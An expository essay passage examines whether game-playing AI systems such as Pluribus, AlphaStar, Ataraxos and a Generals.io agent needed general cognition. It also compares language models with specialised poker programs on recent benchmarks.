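These programs work out most of their play in training, before the match. A person has to reason during the game because many of the situations she meets are new to her. A program that has played more games than anyone could in a lifetime has usually trained on similar situations and already has a response. Libratus and Pluribus also calculate during a hand, since poker leaves time for it, but only to search for a strategy that leaves the other players no profitable reply.

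The strength of the evidence varies by row. In two-player poker, there is a proof that an equilibrium player doesn't need to know who she is facing. For StarCraft and Dota, the evidence is only that the trained networks won. The row on hidden units has the weakest evidence, because nobody measured how much the finished AlphaStar relied on its memory.

### Stratego, where far more is hidden

Poker has rather little hidden information. An opponent holds one of at most 1,326 pairs of cards, so a program can keep a separate number for each pair, as Libratus and DeepStack do when they solve part of a hand. This approach might work only because there are so few possible pairs.

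Stratego is a good test of whether hidden information requires general cognition. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks on a board, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only when it fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, too many to list. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that avoids this problem by not using search. It learned through self-play to play at the level of human experts. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DeepNash ranked third among players on the Gravon games site.

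In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues beat the best human Stratego players with a search program called Ataraxos. They explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that it samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces instead of listing them all. The samples come from the belief network mentioned in the discussion of OpenAI Five. For each move it considers, Ataraxos plays the game forward from these samples, up to 40 moves deep, using its own policy for both sides. It averages its predictions of the result, shifts some probability towards the moves that did well, and draws its move at random from the new probabilities. This takes a little over a second per move.

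Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The researchers spread the games over three weeks, partly so that Niemeijer could look for weaknesses, and told him that the program would not adapt to him. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against attendees at the world championship in August 2025. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training cost a few thousand dollars.

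Like Pluribus, Ataraxos estimates hidden information by assuming that its opponent plays as it would. Its estimate is the same for a world champion and a beginner who have made the same moves. Handling a huge amount of hidden information therefore required a better sampling method, but not a model of the individual opponent.

### Four conditions the games share

This kind of preparation depends on features that all these games have in common.

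The rules of poker, StarCraft and Dota 2 stay fixed while a program learns and plays. When new versions of Dota did change the rules, OpenAI's staff had to keep adapting their network. DeepMind kept AlphaStar off StarCraft maps it had not trained on.

The results are also easy to score, for example by chips won or lost or flags captured. A program can therefore learn from millions of results without anyone judging whether a win was worthwhile.

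A computer can simulate the games quickly and exactly, so a program can make mistakes in training without consequence. Ataraxos finished 163 million games in a week of training. Sokota and colleagues therefore limit their hopes for the method to problems for which people can build fast, accurate simulators.

Finally, the sides have opposed interests, so a program can prepare for the most damaging opponent instead of the actual one. This is not safe in games with a partner, such as Hanabi or Overcooked. Six-player poker is an intermediate case, because the approach lacks the guarantee it has in two-player games, but Pluribus still won.

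Few tasks outside games meet all four conditions. Someone negotiating a lease can propose a clause that nobody had thought of, may not know for years whether the deal was good, can't repeat the meeting a million times, and would like to stay on good terms with the landlord. The success of the four programs is little evidence about what a machine would need to negotiate a lease.

### How narrow the programs were

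The published results give no sign that any of the four programs could use its abilities outside its own game, and several signs that they were narrow. DeepMind trained a separate network for each StarCraft race. OpenAI Five could play only a small share of Dota's heroes. Libratus and Pluribus store their strategies as probabilities for particular hold'em situations, which couldn't be used in another game.

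Despite these restrictions, the neural networks may have learned something reusable. In a small test, for example, OpenAI Five's early learning slowed only moderately with a much larger pool of heroes. A direct test would be to train AlphaStar's network on a different strategy game and see whether it learned faster than an untrained network, but the main papers on AlphaStar and OpenAI Five report no such test. Each program trained on one game, and it is a reasonable guess, though not established, that what it learned was equally narrow.

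The methods transfer between games much better than the programs do. Sokota and colleagues used the techniques behind Ataraxos to build strong programs for Hanabi, the Chinese card game dou dizhu and a shorter form of Stratego. But people had to apply the techniques to each new game, and each program had to learn its game from scratch.

### AlphaStar was not superhuman

AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked players but below the best professionals. Perhaps beating them requires the general reasoning that it lacked. If so, the claim that real-time play under fog of war doesn't require general cognition would hold only up to a certain level of skill.

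This objection is fair for StarCraft II, because AlphaStar is evidence only about play at Grandmaster level. A player who reviewed its published games counted a win rate of about 55% against Grandmaster opponents, according to the comments on a 2019 LessWrong post about AlphaStar.

A simpler game, Generals.io, suggests that neither hidden information nor real-time play requires general cognition. Two players, each moving twice a second, spread their armies across a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and try to capture each other's hidden base. They see only their own squares and the ones next to them. For *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a network for seven days on four graphics processors by having it play against its current self. They used no human games, no league and no reward except for winning or losing. During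 two months on the public server in 2026, the network came first in all ten weekly rankings. By September 20, 2026, it had beaten the two highest-rated human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

The Generals.io result shows that a program can be superhuman in real time with most of the map hidden. But a Generals.io player has only a few thousand possible actions per turn, compared with about 10²⁶ in StarCraft II, and it is still unknown whether the same approach would reach the top level in a game that large.

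### Whether the exploits show that something was missing

When MaNa kept raiding its base, AlphaStar never learned to leave a few units at home. This failure could suggest that robust play requires understanding why a plan is failing, and that the programs did well only until an opponent found a weakness to exploit.

In two-player zero-sum games, robustness has an exact definition, low exploitability, and a program can achieve it by playing an equilibrium strategy without understanding anything. In practice, its robustness depends on how close training brings it to equilibrium. Libratus used more calculation to remove most of the rounding errors that had hurt Claudico, with no new insight into its opponents. The Generals.io agent stayed the same for its whole two months, and every game was on public record. Its strongest opponent had 256 games to find a weakness and won 26% of them. This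 is closer to a proper test of repeated play than anything AlphaStar or OpenAI Five went through, although Straka and colleagues did not measure exploitability and nobody offered a prize for breaking the agent.

The objection is right that a person can notice something going wrong and change course, even against an attack she has never seen, whereas a fixed program must already be prepared for that attack or something like it. Preparation can replace noticing when somebody can list the rules and simulate the game, but it may not in other settings.

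### Opponent models that nobody built

The networks may have learned to model their opponents without being designed to. Decoders recovered forecasts of enemy attacks from OpenAI Five's memory, and the Generals.io agent is a more precise example. Straka and colleagues examined its attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which areas of the map influence a calculation. One head seemed to follow the likely position of the enemy base. They divided the map into 64 patches and checked where this head's attention peaked over 2,048 self-play games.

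| Stage of the game | Peak on the correct patch | Within one patch of it |
|---|---|---|
| Before meeting the enemy | 3% | 23% |
| After meeting the enemy, base still hidden | 32% | 79% |
| Base revealed | 94% | 99% |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% |

The middle figures are the most interesting because the network receives the base's position as an input once a unit has spotted it. After the first contact, the head did far better than chance, but chance is an easy standard to beat. The map rules keep the bases at least 17 steps apart, and the direction enemy units come from gives a clue to where their base is, so a few lines of code might also do well. Straka and colleagues also caution that their figures don't establish whether the head affects the agent's moves.

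If the head does what it appears to do, these programs did infer something about the other side, though nobody built that inference in. What researchers have found so far is an estimate of where a base is. Much like a poker range, it estimates a hidden fact rather than what a particular person thinks, and it would be useless in any other game.

The strongest hand-written Generals.io program, Human.exe, uses an explicit model to track armies that have disappeared into the fog and work out where the enemy base must be. It lost all 13 of its rated games against the trained network. The two programs differ in almost everything else, so these results don't show whether explicit models help, but they do show that having one was not enough to beat the network.

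### Thinking done by the researchers

Perhaps the programs relied on the general cognition of the people who built them. Brown and Sandholm chose which bet sizes to include in their poker programs. OpenAI's staff set the size of every reward for the Dota 2 program. AlphaStar first learned from human games, in which players had already worked out what to build, and in DeepMind's smaller tests it played very badly without them.

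Later work suggests that much of this help saved time but was not essential. An earlier Generals.io program needed expert replays and extra rewards for intermediate progress, but Straka and colleagues used neither for their final agent. In a smaller comparison, an agent trained with extra rewards was 150 rating points ahead of one trained without them after a day, but only 90 points ahead after two days. Ataraxos also had no human games to learn from.

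Both cases still involved some human help. The Generals.io agent trained first on maps where the bases were 2 to 6 squares apart, because an untrained agent making random moves almost never finds a distant base. Its designers also gave it a running record of the opponent's total army and territory, because they knew these totals were informative. In every one of these projects, people chose the game, wrote the simulator, defined success and noticed when training had gone wrong.

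The objection is right that the programs' designers used general reasoning, but this does not show that playing the game requires it. A calculator can multiply without understanding arithmetic, even though its designers understood it.

### LaVictoire on causal reasoning

DeepMind (2019) described games like StarCraft as a way to develop flexible agents for complex real-world domains. Within days of the AlphaStar paper, however, LaVictoire (2019) responded on the forum LessWrong with *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress*. LaVictoire praised the program as an advance in reinforcement learning (RL) but argued that it was not much of a step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it barely played the "strategy" part of a strategy game.

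In LaVictoire's account, AlphaStar learned to avoid mistakes because agents that made them lost to agents in the training league that exploited them. Its training never produced the thought a person might have, "If I do this, my opponent could do that, so I had better do something else." The final agent behaves as if it had reasoned this way, but only about strategies that came up in the league. LaVictoire gives the example of the Zerg agents, which settled on early attacks that are easy to stop if one expects them. As a result, the agents playing the other two races never practised against a Zerg player who builds for the late game.

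AlphaStar won four of its five games against Serral at BlizzCon in November 2019. Commenting on these games, LaVictoire withdrew a remark that DeepMind was giving up on StarCraft but kept the main argument. AlphaStar's one loss fits that argument well. Playing Terran, it built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack and kept building them while Serral's late-game army destroyed them.

One commenter on the post asked what "genuine" causal reasoning meant, arguing that it is a kind of computation, so training could in principle find it as it finds others. The policy network of DeepMind's Go program plays at a professional level without looking ahead, even in positions that were not in its training data. On this view, StarCraft needs a larger network and more training, not a different kind of thinking. Another commenter pointed out that the real world has even more possible states than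 StarCraft, so learning to act in such a vast space is itself progress towards general intelligence. A third had claimed that AlphaStar never scouts enemy buildings, but withdrew the claim after two members of the AlphaStar team showed examples on a talk show. AlphaStar did scout for buildings, though less well than it did other things.

Lost games can't settle the dispute, because a network that had learned to reason about consequences might also play badly against a late-game Zerg army if it had never seen one. A more informative test would be to change a rule, such as the price of a unit, and see whether the program altered its plans without further training. DeepMind reported no such experiment.

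AlphaStar is a particularly clear case of high-level play without general cognition if LaVictoire is right. His critics' view implies that some general-purpose reasoning may have been forming inside the network, and that more training would have produced more of it. About a year later LaVictoire still stood by his post and extended its argument to GPT-3, an early large language model that he thought also lacked anything like a causal model.

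### Drexler on learning and competence

Eric Drexler (2019) reaches a related conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argues that people picture advanced AI too much as a mind, and proposes looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what tasks the systems perform. General intelligence could then be a large collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, with no central agent. In a 2018 talk at the conference EA Global, he said that "comprehensive" has the same role in his model as "general" has in artificial general intelligence.

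Drexler argues that common definitions of superintelligence conflate the ability to learn with the ability to perform, which can be separate in practice. A person who plays well has learned to play and keeps learning. AlphaStar learned in a data centre and then competed with fixed weights. It played well without being a quick learner, so opponents could repeat a trick that had worked against it.

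The games are a favourable case for Drexler because their fixed rules and clear scores make it easy to define where the service begins and ends. In *Review of Eric Drexler, Reframing Superintelligence*, Scott Alexander (2019) grants that such services could be safer and easier to control than a general agent. He also raises the concern that malicious people could misuse them, and notes that some researchers still worry about superintelligent agents. Even if such services are possible, developers may go on to build general agents.

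Large language models are a harder case, since one model can write code, translate and play cards. Drexler's response, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, applies the same framework to them and describes general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. Poker has since become a convenient game for comparing them with specialized programs.

### General models at the poker table

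Google launched Game Arena in 2025 on Kaggle, its platform for data science contests, to let language models compete at games. The company's announcement, *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, said that specialised game programs would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Poker joined the platform on February 2, 2026, when the eight highest-ranked models began a three-day knockout at two-player no-limit hold'em (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). OpenAI's o3 had won an earlier five-day contest among nine models in autumn 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reported that most of those models played well but struggled with bluffing and basic arithmetic.

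Such contests rank language models against each other, so the winner may still be weak. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) instead measured them against a strong fixed opponent, a program from GTO Wizard, which sells software for studying poker. The program approximates an equilibrium and calculates during play. Each model played 5,000 hands with no tools and only a text description of the game. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) then gave some newer models written guidance from poker experts. The table gives results against GTO Wizard's program in mbb/game, with publication dates unless otherwise noted.

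| Player | Date | Plain instructions | With expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2026 | −1,362 ± 256 | not tested |
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | March 2026 | −160 ± 30 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | March 2026 | −178 ± 37 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high reasoning | May 2026 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| A player who folds whenever possible | March 2026 | −646 ± 33 | |
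| Slumbot, the 2018 computer champion | played in 2022 | −194 ± 41 | |

Programs beat professionals at poker in 2017 without general ability. In the spring of 2026, general ability was not yet enough to play evenly with an equilibrium program, and all the models lost. But the gap had narrowed quickly. GPT-4, released in 2023, lost about twice as much as a player who folds at every chance. GPT-5.5 lost somewhat less than Slumbot, although the margins of error are too wide to be sure which did better.

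The scores probably overstate how well the language models play, because GTO Wizard's program does not adapt to take advantage of predictable play. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 reraised before the flop only with the very best hands, so an observant opponent would know to fold. Unlike Pluribus, the models seemed to look for the best play with the cards they held, without considering which other hands they or their opponents could have. GPT-5.3 also misread its own cards about 2% of the time, usually getting wrong whether they were the same suit.

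Li and colleagues note that language models can explain pot odds and bluffing frequencies fluently, then apply the wrong principle to the hand they are playing. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) calls this a "knowing-doing gap". PokerSkill narrows it with ordinary code that classifies the situation, looks up advice written for it and rules out unreasonable actions. The model then makes the final choice. The advice covers about 60 betting patterns. Its writers had learned much of what they know from equilibrium solvers, so part of the improvement comes indirectly from the kind of calculation that Libratus used.

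Two other projects combine general and narrow systems more openly. In ToolPoker, the program from *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, a language model consults a solver for its moves and then explains them. *Husky Hold'em Benchmark* (2025), by Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, asked language models to write poker programs, which then played each other at six-player tables. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. Here the general model writes the program, as Brown and Sandholm did, and the narrow program plays, which is close to what Drexler had in mind.

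Speed is a further obstacle in real-time games. GPT-5.3's 5,000 poker hands took 446 hours of running time, more than five minutes per hand. They cost $1,041, while computing Pluribus's whole blueprint would have cost about $144. AlphaStar could act 22 times in five seconds, so a model that deliberates for minutes can't play StarCraft II in the same way. *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, a 2023 benchmark by Ma and colleagues, instead uses a chain of summaries.

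### Whether language models model their opponents

A language model can write down what it thinks of another player, which the four programs didn't do. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (April 2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet play 100 hands of poker together. In half of the sessions, the agents could keep notes between hands. Those agents soon wrote descriptions of one another, such as that a player "folds to aggression on the turn", and sometimes of what another player thought of them. Agents without notes did neither.

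The notes were not very accurate. Of the 56 labels that Lin and Hou could check against actual play, 55.4% pointed in the right direction, which is not distinguishable from chance in a sample that small. The more emphatic labels did tend to be about players who were unusual. All the players were copies of one model, so there may have been few differences to find. The agents changed their play after writing a label, but the results don't show that this won them more chips.

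In *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026), Xie, Zhao and Wilson used a simpler game to find out where the difficulty lies. Every round, a hider and a seeker each pick one of two hiding places. The seeker wins if the choices match; otherwise the hider wins. The opponents were programs with known rules for forming beliefs about the other player, so the researchers could check a model's estimates against the truth.

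GPT-5.4 was much better at using a correct account of its opponent's beliefs than at working one out. When it had to estimate what its opponent expected it to do from earlier rounds alone, its estimates were less accurate than answering 50% every time. When Xie and colleagues told it the opponent's actual beliefs, it chose the best action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%.
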